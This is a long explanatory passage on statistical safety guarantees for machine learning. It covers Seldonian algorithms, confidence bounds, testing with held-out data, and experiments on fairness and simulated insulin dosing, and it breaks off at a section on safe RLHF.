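The 1 per cent is an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. The true rate may be far below it or, if the test happened to draw unusually few harmful answers, above it. Neither it nor the 95 per cent is the chance that the next answer is harmful. The rate also averages over different prompts. Nazeri and colleagues instead bound the chance of harm for a single fixed prompt, where only the model's choice of words is random. Temperature controls how random that choice is. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one temperature and four at a higher one.

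In some systems, the input alone determines the outcome. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, study guardrails, which are filters that block malicious queries to a language model. Their filter always gives the same verdict on the same query. If it misses 5 per cent of attacks, a given attack gets through either every time or never, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it.

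A 95 per cent guarantee can also apply to a model's average cost. Chittepu and colleagues call a model unacceptable if its average cost exceeds a limit. If the limit is zero, the model with 99 mild answers and one terrible one is acceptable by definition, whatever the confidence level.

The two numbers do give a bound on the next answer if one also averages over the training data. Suppose that, with probability at least 95 per cent, an algorithm returns a model that gives harmful answers at most 1 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the remaining 5 per cent of training sets produce models that are always harmful. Before anyone collects the data, the chance that the eventual model's first answer is harmful is therefore at most

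0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6 per cent. *Conformal Policy Control* limits a combined average of this kind directly. A limit of 6 per cent would allow every training set to produce a model that is harmful 6 per cent of the time. It would also allow six training sets in a hundred to produce a model that is always harmful, provided the others produce harmless ones. The paper describes its own guarantee as tighter on average and the high-probability kind as better protection against the worst outcomes.

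### Choosing among solutions that look safe

Thomas and colleagues apply the probability to whatever the algorithm returns. In their paper's supplement, they consider and reject two simpler formulations.

One possible meaning is to maximise f(θ) subject to Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe solutions. But nothing in this condition is random. A particular line for scoring job applicants either has a gap of at most 0.1 among all future applicants or it does not, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1. The condition therefore restricts the search to safe solutions, which the employer cannot identify.

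The other formulation uses a degree of belief, B, based on the data:

maximise f(θ) subject to B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm might, for instance, treat a solution as safe when a 95 per cent upper bound on its g is at most zero. If a single unsafe solution is chosen in advance, the probability that it passes this test is at most 5 per cent. But the algorithm searches through many solutions, and it could return any unsafe one that passes. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Thomas and colleagues use this to show that the probability of returning an unsafe solution can be as high as δ times the number of solutions, or 1 if that is smaller.

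Suppose there are 20 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the safety test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the unsafe candidates also score higher on the objective than the safe ones, the algorithm returns an unsafe solution about 64 per cent of the time. If instead no two unsafe candidates ever pass on the same data set, their chances add up to 100 per cent, and the algorithm always returns an unsafe solution.

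Even when each policy's harm estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the policy that looks safest tends to be too low. *Conformal Policy Control* relates this problem to the "optimizer's curse", the tendency to overestimate the value of the option that looks best. Suppose 20 policies all do the same amount of harm, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 1.9 points too low on average.

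A Seldonian algorithm avoids this by testing a single candidate on data that was not used to choose it. Another solution is to test every candidate more strictly. Jawad and colleagues generate N versions of the instructions for what their filter should block, and test each one with a failure probability of δ/N. With 20 versions and a δ of 5 per cent, each test may have at most a 0.25 per cent chance of passing an unsafe version. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any unsafe version passes is then at most 5 per cent, so the user can choose any version that passes, normally the one that blocks the fewest harmless queries.

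This correction requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the test data. Jawad and colleagues' other method uses the results of earlier instructions to write new ones, so it limits how much information from the held-out data reaches the search. A new version must first look safe on the training data. If the held-out data support that result, the search receives only that fact. If they don't, the search receives a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

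### Several constraints at once

Thomas and colleagues let users set several constraints, each with its own failure probability, and the guarantee covers each constraint separately. With ten constraints that each hold with probability 95 per cent, the algorithm can have up to a 50 per cent chance of returning a solution that breaks at least one. The chance is about 40 per cent if the failures are independent, and 5 per cent if they always happen together.

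A user who wants all ten to hold together with probability 95 per cent can combine them into one measure,

g = max(g₁, g₂, …, g₁₀)

which is positive whenever any of the ten is. Alternatively, the user can give each constraint a failure probability of 0.5 per cent, so that the sum is 5. Jawad and colleagues add up failure probabilities in the same way when they guarantee both that their filter misses few attacks and that it lets through nearly as many harmless queries as the best version that passed. If each part may fail 5 per cent of the time, the two hold together with probability at least 90 per cent.

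The same problem arises over time. A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident at each step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident over 1,000 independent steps. Wachi and colleagues use the term "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run.

### The model in hand

The guarantee for an algorithm with a δ of 0.05 covers all possible trainings, including those in which the algorithm finds no candidate that passes its test and returns nothing. It therefore does not imply that a model the algorithm has returned has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

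Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 900 unsafe candidates and 100 safe ones. The test passes 5 per cent of the unsafe candidates (45) and 80 per cent of the safe ones (80). The algorithm has returned an unsafe model in 4.5 per cent of runs, which is within the guaranteed 5 per cent. But 45 of the 125 models it returned, or 36 per cent, are unsafe. If every candidate were unsafe, every returned model would be unsafe, and the guarantee would still hold.

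Frequentist statisticians, who define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, would reply that the guarantee is about the procedure, not any one model. Its advantage is that it holds whatever the truth is. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to certify policies, stresses that the intervals' confidence level holds for every sample size and every true failure rate. Nobody has to estimate beforehand how many candidates are unsafe, a number that a developer might prefer to underestimate. This answer suits a regulator who applies one test to thousands of models and wants to limit how many unsafe ones get through, but it is less helpful to a hospital about to deploy a single model.

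Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, so they can give a probability that a particular model is safe. They start with a prior, which is how likely they consider each possible rate of harm before the test, and update it with the data. Suppose the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and all 299 answers in the test are harmless. The probability that the true rate is at most 1 per cent is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent, and the probability that the next answer is harmful is 1/301, or about 0.3 per cent.

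With this prior, the Bayesian probability is almost the same as the frequentist confidence, so confusing the two matters little. It can matter a lot with a different prior. In the example of the 1,000 trainings, someone who knew that nine in ten candidates were unsafe would put the chance that a returned model is unsafe at 36 per cent. Few developers know what proportion of their own candidates are unsafe.

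Selection is less of a problem for a Bayesian with the right prior. If every possible data set leads to a solution with at most a 5 per cent posterior probability of being unsafe, then the overall probability of returning an unsafe solution is also at most 5 per cent, however many candidates the algorithm searched. But this overall probability is an average over the populations that the prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities. The algorithm might return unsafe solutions most of the time in a population that the prior makes very unlikely, whereas a Seldonian guarantee has to hold in that population too.

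## Seldonian algorithms: a model must pass a test to be returned

A guarantee that must hold in every population can't come from a list of safe solutions, because a line that is safe for one pool of applicants may be unsafe for another. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the designer choose an algorithm instead of a solution:

maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each constraint i

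Thomas and colleagues call this a Seldonian optimisation problem. The objective f now scores the algorithm. For the employer, f could be the returned line's accuracy on new applicants, averaged over all the training sets the employer might have collected. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so they call an algorithm Seldonian if it meets the constraints, regardless of its score on f.

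This formulation moves work from the user to the algorithm's designer. The employer chooses only g and δ and doesn't have to find a weight λ. The designer has to show in advance that the algorithm will meet the constraint for every g it accepts. An older method, chance-constrained programming, also limits the probability of a bad outcome, but it usually requires the user to know the data's distribution.

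A Seldonian formulation can easily slip back into constraining the solution. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) writes the problem as a search over policies P with the condition Pr(g(P) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g is a fixed function of the policy and positive values are good. For any given policy, the probability is therefore either 0 or 1, which is why Thomas and colleagues rejected this formulation.

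### Defining a harm without measuring it

The user has to define g without knowing its value for any solution. For regression, Thomas and colleagues let the user supply a function whose estimates of g from data are right on average. The employer's function could take one applicant from each group and subtract one prediction error from the other. The average difference over all such pairs is the gap between the groups, and the algorithm does the averaging.

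Their classification algorithm accepts typed formulas. So does a free software package that Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023). A user who wants a lender's model to approve men and women at similar rates can write

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

where PR is the positive rate, the share of a group for whom the model's prediction is "yes".

Some measures, such as the ratio of two positive rates, have no estimate that is right on average. For these, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and finds the worst ratio that the intervals allow. If women's rate is between 46 and 50 per cent and men's is between 52 and 56 per cent, women's rate is at least 46/56, or 82 per cent, of men's. That would satisfy a rule that the lower rate must be at least 80 per cent of the higher.

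Other harms are hard to put into a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. For systems that make a series of decisions, Thomas and colleagues require only that the user be able to recognise a bad outcome. The user scores each recorded episode −1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the algorithm estimates how often a new policy would cause it.

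### One candidate and one test

The algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built for regression and classification work in three steps.

First, the algorithm splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. The regression algorithm puts 20 per cent in D₁ and 80 per cent in D₂.

Second, it uses D₁ to select a single candidate, θ_c. The employer's most accurate line has a gap of 0.67 and would fail the test that follows, so the algorithm predicts whether each line it considers would pass. It does this by applying the test's formula to the line's gap in D₁, using the number of data points in D₂. It then picks the most accurate line that it predicts will pass.

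These predictions tend to be too optimistic, because the search compares many lines on the same data. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) corrects for this by doubling the width of the confidence interval during the search, as Thomas and colleagues do in some of their algorithms.

Third, the algorithm runs a safety test on D₂. It computes an upper bound U that is at least as large as g(θ_c) with probability 1 − δ. If U is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

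One way to compute U is Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent measurements of g that all lie in a range of width b,

U = average + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

The second term is a safety margin, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. The margin can also be calculated with Student's t-test, in which case it depends on how much the measurements vary in the sample.

The employer's gap could favour either group, so Thomas and colleagues check separately that d is at most 0.1 and that it is at least −0.1, allowing each check a failure probability of δ/2. This is stricter than necessary. A gap can't be both too high and too low, so an unacceptable line violates only one of the two limits, and each check could use the full δ.

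### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short. Take any D₁, which determines the candidate θ_c.

- If g(θ_c) ≤ 0, the algorithm cannot return anything unacceptable. It returns either the candidate or No Solution Found, and the framework defines g as zero for No Solution Found.
- If g(θ_c) > 0, the algorithm returns the candidate only if U ≤ 0. The upper bound is then below the true value. Since the candidate doesn't depend on D₂, this happens with probability at most δ.

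The probability of returning an unacceptable solution is therefore at most δ for every D₁, and so it is at most δ overall.

The proof holds for any method of selecting the candidate that does not use the held-out data, as Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* points out. A bad method only makes the algorithm return No Solution Found more often. The proof also assumes that the points in D₂ are independent draws from the population the solution will be used on, and that U is a valid bound.

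Reusing the held-out data after revising the model in response to the test results invalidates the second step. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100 held-out prompts, and five of them produce harmful answers. The developer adds a filter that blocks those five prompts and repeats the test. The chatbot produces no harmful answers this time, although its rate of harm on new prompts has hardly changed. Because the developer used D₂ to choose the filter, the candidate depends on D₂, and U is no longer a valid bound on its harm.

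In a less blatant form of reuse, a developer responds to a failed test by training a new model without looking at the prompts, then tests it on the same data. Luo and colleagues rule this out too, because each extra test gives another unacceptable model a chance to pass by luck.

Using fresh data for every test makes each result valid, but the risk still adds up over repeated runs. Thomas and colleagues note that running the algorithm k times can raise the probability of returning at least one unacceptable solution to kδ. With a δ of 5 per cent and a new model every month, that probability could reach 60 per cent in a year. A developer could keep the total at 5 per cent by giving the k-th run a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these probabilities never add up to more than δ, but later runs would need more and more data.

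### How much data a test needs

Suppose a user will accept a model if at most 5 per cent of its answers are harmful, and sets δ to 0.05. Each trial scores 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so b is 1.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2m), where m is the number of trials. Even if every answer is harmless, the model passes only when this margin is at most 0.05, which requires at least 600 trials. With 1,000 trials the margin is 0.039, so the model passes if at most 1.1 per cent of its test answers are harmful.

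The exact binomial bound, the Clopper–Pearson method of the previous section, needs much less data. Fifty-nine harmless answers in a row are enough, because a model that is harmful 5 per cent of the time would give them with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent.

| | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials needed to certify a harm rate of at most 5% | 600 | 59 |
| Harmful answers allowed in 1,000 trials | 11 | 38 |
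| Chance that a model with a true harm rate of 3% passes with 1,000 trials | Under 0.01% | About 94% |
| Clean trials needed to certify a harm rate of at most one in a million | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |

Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding here because it has to hold for any measurements between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as possible, whereas rare harms vary little. In the test with 1,000 trials, a model with a harm rate just above 5 per cent would pass less than once in a billion tests, although the user was willing to accept one pass in twenty. The inequality's advantage over the binomial bound is that it also works for graded harm scores.

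A model with a true harm rate of 1 per cent, well within the limit, passes the smallest possible test, 59 harmless answers in a row, only 55 per cent of the time. Rare disasters require far larger tests. Even with the better bound, certifying a harm rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a single failure (last row of the table), and somebody has to be able to tell whether each trial was harmful.

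### Approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true. The usual assumption is that the sample average is normally distributed, as Student's t-test requires.

The t-test can need far less data than Hoeffding's inequality. If the employer's predictions and the true aptitudes all lie between −3 and 3, an error lies between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors lies between −12 and 12, so b is 24. With four fifths of the applicants held out and paired off between the groups, Hoeffding's margin falls to 0.1 only when there are about 266,000 applicants, even for a line with no gap. The differences for such a line have a standard deviation of only about 1.4. The t-test uses this standard deviation instead of b, and its margin falls to 0.1 with about 2,000 applicants.

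In simulations, Thomas and colleagues' Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line more often than not. The t-test version needed around 10,000. They ran 200 trials at each sample size. The Hoeffding version never returned a line with a gap above 0.1, and the t-test version did so in less than 5 per cent of trials. (Strictly, even the Hoeffding version is approximate here, because normally distributed aptitudes have no upper or lower limit.)

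How much the approximation weakens protection depends on how common the harm is. In the test with 1,000 trials, the t-test would allow 39 harmful answers instead of 38, and a model with a harm rate just over 5 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time. This loss of protection is small, but it is much larger for rare harms, as in the previous section's test of 100 answers, and rare harms are often the most serious.

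Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by pointing out that high-risk medical research also relies on them. They ask designers to state the false assumptions openly, and warn against turning a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one just by assuming that the data are normal. Later work has not always followed this advice. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) calls its algorithm's guarantee a proof, but when the algorithm uses the t-test, the theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Readers have to check the assumptions to tell whether the guarantee is exact or approximate.

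Thomas and colleagues suggest trying the empirical Bernstein bound as an alternative to Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it is valid for any bounded measurements, but it also uses how much they vary in the sample, as the t-test does.

### Testing many candidates

Testing only one candidate can be wasteful. If it narrowly fails, a slightly more cautious candidate might have passed, but the algorithm cannot validly test that one on the same data. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether testing several candidates would be better.

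Learn then Test, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests several settings of a trained model, such as different harm scores above which a filter blocks an answer. The designer lists the settings before looking at the test data. For each one, the method tests the hypothesis that the harm rate is above the limit, and approves the setting if the test rejects that hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests so that the probability of approving even one unacceptable setting is at most δ. The user can then pick any approved setting, such as the one that blocks the fewest answers.

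The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of settings, as Jawad and colleagues do. With 20 settings, each test then needs 117 clean trials, only about twice the 59 needed when testing a single setting.

If the settings have a natural order, the designer can avoid dividing δ among them. The designer tests each setting with the full δ, starting with the strictest threshold, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can approve an unacceptable setting only if it approves the first unacceptable one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The designer must choose the order without using the test data. A bad order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but an early failure can end the search before it reaches any useful setting.

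### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also tried their algorithms on the Brazilian students' grades, where least squares had underrated women relative to men by 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 4. They limited the gap between the average errors for men and women to 0.05, with a δ of 0.05.

They trained each algorithm on all the students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. A small neural network and a random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns than least squares, each had a gap of 0.27. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned a line every time, with a gap of 0.03. The gap was also 0.03 with a penalty of weight 0.1 added to its objective, whereas the same penalty without a safety test had hardly reduced the gap. The quasi-Seldonian predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

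This shows that the method can work on real data with a modest loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence for the 5 per cent failure probability. Any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by only one student in each, so the runs are almost repeats of a single run.

A second experiment tests the failure probability better. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Each definition compares men and women on how often the classifier predicts an average of at least 3.0, or on how often it is wrong. For each definition and each training set size, they ran 250 trials, each with a newly drawn training set. They checked each classifier on a larger set of other students.

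The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5 per cent of trials, for all five definitions and at every sample size. But with little data they often returned No Solution Found, which counts as meeting the limit, and some of the classifiers they returned were inaccurate. With enough data they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives.

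Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithms with standard classifiers, which usually broke the limits at every sample size, and with two methods designed for fairness. Fairlearn lets the user set a tolerance for several kinds of unfairness, and Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's predictions. Each broke the limit for at least one definition of fairness. The comparison was partly unequal because neither method supported all five definitions, and Thomas and colleagues had to substitute a different definition for three of them when running Fairlearn. But when the training set was small, both methods also often failed on definitions they were built for.

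Seldonian ML later repeated the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn that supports more of the definitions. It ran 50 trials at each sample size and limited the difference in positive rates to 0.2, instead of the original paper's 0.15. Of the Seldonian algorithms, it tested only the quasi-Seldonian one. The newer Fairlearn was close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the older version had never reached. But it still broke the fairness limits, and it broke the 80 per cent rule with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never broke the limits, but it needed the most data to return a model.

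Fairlearn has no safety test, so these results are evidence about testing more than about how Fairlearn trains a model. Thomas and colleagues point out that a designer could use Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm. The proof holds for any method of selecting a candidate, so the designer could train the classifier with Fairlearn and return it only if it passes a test on held-out data.

### When the algorithm returns nothing

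An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies every constraint, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that a Seldonian algorithm is useful. Thomas and colleagues accept this but reply that a sensible objective f would give such an algorithm a low score.

A better answer is a proof that the algorithm will return a solution if it has enough data. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for systems that choose an action for each person and then see only the result of that action. Weber and colleagues adapted RobinHood's proof to show that their own algorithm, ELF, returns an acceptable solution with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

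The theorem requires at least one solution to lie strictly inside the limit. The safety margin shrinks as the amount of data grows, so it eventually becomes smaller than that solution's distance from the limit. The theorem also assumes that performance on the sample approaches true performance and that the results of candidate selection vary smoothly enough, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough.

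Weber and colleagues tested ELF, which limits harm that appears after a decision, such as a fall in savings two years after a bank turns down a loan. They used records of young people in foster care to predict who would later have a full-time job, and simulated a later outcome that depended partly on the prediction. ELF had to ensure that neither Black nor White people did worse on average than under the existing classifier, with at most a 10 per cent chance of failure for each group.

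ELF returned no classifier when it had fewer than 1,000 records. With 4,096 records, it returned one in 91 per cent of trials when predictions strongly affected the outcome. All the classifiers it returned met both constraints. It returned fewer classifiers as the effect of predictions weakened. If predictions have no effect, every classifier produces the same outcomes as the existing one and lies exactly on the limit, which is the case the theorem excludes.

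More data also can't help when the constraints conflict. Suppose the employer requires the two groups' average predictions to differ by at most 0.1, and their average errors to differ by at most 0.1 too. Since the average aptitudes differ by 2, any line that meets the first requirement has average errors that differ by at least 1.9. No line meets both requirements, so a Seldonian algorithm should almost always return No Solution Found. But the user sees the same message when there is too little data. Thomas and colleagues say that how to explain the difference to users is an open problem.

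Returning no solution is also only as safe as what the user does instead. Thomas and colleagues have in mind users who can keep using an existing way of making decisions. They acknowledge that the framework may not suit a task that requires a new solution immediately. Because the framework sets g to zero for No Solution Found, it treats keeping the current method as acceptable even if that method does more harm than the rejected candidate.

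### Harms outside the constraint

A Seldonian guarantee covers only the g that the user wrote down. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), one reviewer objected that the paper relied too heavily on the word "fair". The reviewer argued that the paper provides a way to make a model meet chosen statistical properties, with fairness measures as examples.

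The distinction mattered in Weber and colleagues' experiment. Besides ELF, they ran quasi-Seldonian algorithms that enforced ordinary fairness definitions, which compare a classifier's predictions or errors between groups. The resulting classifiers never met both limits on later harm. Weber and colleagues also note that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias, because the mathematics is the same for any g.

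Thomas and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that users can change g, whereas many fairness methods have one built-in definition. This helps users who know which harm to forbid. A user who learns of a new harm after deployment can add a constraint only to the next model.

Luo and colleagues try to cover uses that nobody has specified yet. Their algorithm produces a representation, a numerical summary of each person's data that other developers can use for their own predictions. They define g by the worst case over every model anyone could build on the representation, so no model may give two groups positive predictions at rates that differ by more than a set amount. They can't check every model, so they limit how much information the representation carries about a person's group.

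The strict version of this limit was hard to use. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.2 on census income data, Luo and colleagues had to keep an upper estimate of the information below about 0.0044. The observed difference then stayed near zero, far below 0.2, and predictions of income were relatively poor. In a second experiment, they aimed for a difference of at most 0.08 but raised the information limit to 0.32, based on an estimate of how much stricter the theoretical limit was than necessary. The predictions improved and the difference stayed within 0.08 in at least 90 per cent of trials, but they acknowledge that this version no longer has the formal guarantee.

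### Software and scale

The Seldonian Toolkit lets programmers use these methods without writing their own. One part trains and tests a model. Another repeats this many times on data sets of different sizes to measure how accurate the models are, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often a returned model breaks the constraint. In an example with simulated house prices, Hoag and colleagues required the model to be similarly accurate in two postal areas. The Seldonian algorithm never broke this constraint, while ordinary regression always did, but the Seldonian algorithm was less accurate and returned no model until it had about 1,000 records.

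According to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so its users get approximate guarantees. It also can't train models that lack a fixed set of parameters, such as random forests.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood for selecting candidates with a black-box search, which tries solutions without knowing which direction would improve them. This kind of search is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. The criticism applies to candidate selection and not to the guarantee, so a designer can address it by using a faster search. The toolkit uses a form of gradient descent, and in the repeated grades experiment it needed slightly less data than the original's black-box search.

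For deep neural networks, Seldonian ML's *Tutorial J* proposes training most of the network in the usual way and applying the constraint only to the last layer or layers. The reasoning is that early layers detect general features, such as shapes in an image, that don't need to change to satisfy most constraints. This is a conjecture, but an error in it would not make the result unsafe, because the candidate should fail the test if the last layers can't remove the harm.

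Chittepu and colleagues extend the framework to language models, using the same split and test, and several papers weaken its assumptions by allowing the population to change between training and use. *AI Safety Research*, the website of the UMass group behind the framework, lists a 2022 paper with a machine-checked proof of some components that Seldonian algorithms use to test decision policies.

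## Testing decision policies and language models before use

A safety test needs examples of how a candidate solution performs. Existing records provide these for a model that predicts students' grades, because its predictions do not affect the grades. An insulin policy does affect what happens to the patient, and records kept under the old policy show only what happened after the old doses. The direct way to learn what happens after new doses is to give them to patients, which exposes those patients to the risk the test is meant to prevent.

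### Judging a new policy on old records

Importance sampling uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It weights each record by the likelihood ratio, which is the record's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so records that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one count for more.

Suppose a patient takes either a small or a large dose before each meal. The old policy picks the small dose 80 per cent of the time and the new policy would pick it 40 per cent of the time. The patient has records of 1,000 meals under the old policy.

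| Dose | Old policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio | Cases of low blood sugar | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Large | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 | 120 |

Low blood sugar followed 80 of the 1,000 meals, or 8 per cent. The weighted cases add up to 140, so the estimated rate under the new policy is 14 per cent, although nobody has used the policy yet.

The method works for any measure of harm. Let h be the history of one episode, such as a day of meals, doses and blood sugar readings, and let C(h) be the harm in it. Then

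Σ p_old(h) × [p_new(h) / p_old(h)] × C(h) = Σ p_new(h) × C(h)

because p_old cancels. The left side is an average over the old policy's episodes, which the user can estimate from records, and the right side is the new policy's average harm. The identity requires the old policy to have had some chance of doing anything the new one might do. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a patient always uses the same dose settings, the records cannot show how any other settings would perform.

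The probability of an episode with several steps is the product, over all the steps, of the policy's probability of each action and the probability of what follows it. The probabilities of what follows are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the user doesn't need to know how the patient's body works. This leaves the product of the likelihood ratios at each step, which makes the method fail on long tasks.

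Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at every step, and the new policy always takes the first. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's is then 2 for a step that takes the first action and 0 for a step that takes the second. An episode's weight is the product of these ratios, so a 20-step episode has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, if it takes the first action throughout, and zero otherwise. With 10,000 recorded episodes, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that even one has a nonzero weight.

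In the other 99 per cent of cases, every weighted harm is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the new policy looks harmless whatever it does. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake, but its margin grows with the range of the weighted harm, which here runs from 0 to about a million. A margin of 0.05 with a δ of 0.05 would take about 660 trillion episodes.

The problem is milder when the policies are similar. If the new policy takes the first action 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The average squared ratio is then 1.04 for one step, about 2.2 over 20 steps and about 50 over 100. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of recorded episodes by this average to estimate how many episodes from the new policy would be equally informative. By this rule, 10,000 recorded episodes are equivalent to about 4,600 if each has 20 steps, but only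 about 200 if each has 100.

### From advertisements to insulin

In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh combined importance sampling with confidence bounds in high-confidence policy improvement. Their intended application was digital marketing, where a policy chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page. The user sets a minimum level of performance and a maximum probability of failure, and the algorithm returns a new policy only if the data show, with the required confidence, that it will reach that level.

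The only harm this method can forbid is a fall in the objective. That suits advertising, where a bad policy mainly costs clicks and customers. A diabetes patient, however, might get better average blood sugar from a policy that also causes more dangerous lows. The 2019 framework therefore lets the user score the harm separately and requires that

g(θ) = average harm under θ − average harm under the initial policy

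be at most zero. The algorithm may change the treatment only if it is confident that the change will not increase the harm.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. They used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of such treatments. The patient eats three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times, and before each one injects

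dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are settings that a doctor has to tune for each patient. For a blood sugar of 150, a target of 108 and a 60-gram meal, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give 9.4 units of insulin. These settings were close to the best for this patient. A CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5 give 11.3 units and often caused low blood sugar.

The initial policy draws CF and CR at random each day from a range that includes both pairs. The algorithm could narrow this to any of 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. This design avoids the long product of ratios, because the policies differ only in one random draw per day. With the form of importance sampling used here, the estimate for a smaller range is essentially the average over the days whose settings fell inside it. If there were no such days, the algorithm would reject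 that range.

Because the 27 candidates were fixed in advance, the algorithm tests all of them on the same data and divides δ = 0.05 among the tests. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated score among those that pass. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses the t-test.

For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that uses the same estimates and returns the candidate with the highest estimate. Its objective already penalised low blood sugar, counting a reading below the target twice as heavily as one equally far above it.

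In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes changed the policy with only one month of data and always did with five. The standard algorithm always changed the policy, and with little data the change often made low blood sugar more common. A heavier penalty for low blood sugar would not have fixed this, because blood sugar varies so much from day to day that the candidate policy with the highest estimated score was sometimes worse than the initial policy even on the penalised objective.

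Two hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, since even a rate of 1.5 per cent would produce at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee also required little extra data here. The standard algorithm's failure rate fell to about 5 per cent with roughly 75 days of data, which is about when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning policies frequently. But a doctor using the standard algorithm could not tell that 75 days was enough for this patient.

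### What the simulation leaves out

The new policies increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates either increased high blood sugar or lowered the objective. When the algorithm started from a worse range, it found policies that reduced both problems.

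They repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials for each adult and constraint, and reported failure rates well below 5 per cent throughout. This is weaker evidence about any one adult, because a true failure rate of 9 per cent would produce 32 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

The algorithm also used a second simulated patient, who responded similarly to the first, to reduce the noise in its estimates. A real doctor might not have such a patient. Without the second patient, the algorithm failed more often, but still in well under 5 per cent of trials. The dosing formula ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation left out physical activity. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that more realistic simulations should come before a clinical study.

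Collecting the records can also cause harm. To show which settings were dangerous, the simulated patient was kept on random settings for months, and some of them caused frequent low blood sugar. The constraint does not limit harm during that period. It also compares the new policy only with the initial one, so it allows a dangerous policy if the initial one was equally dangerous.

### Safe RLHF

A language model is also a policy. Its actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words it writes, and an answer may contain hundreds of them. Importance sampling on an old model's answers would therefore produce enormous ratios. Developers rarely need it, because they can test the new model on prompts in private, where harmful answers reach nobody. The hard part is scoring thousands of answers for harm.

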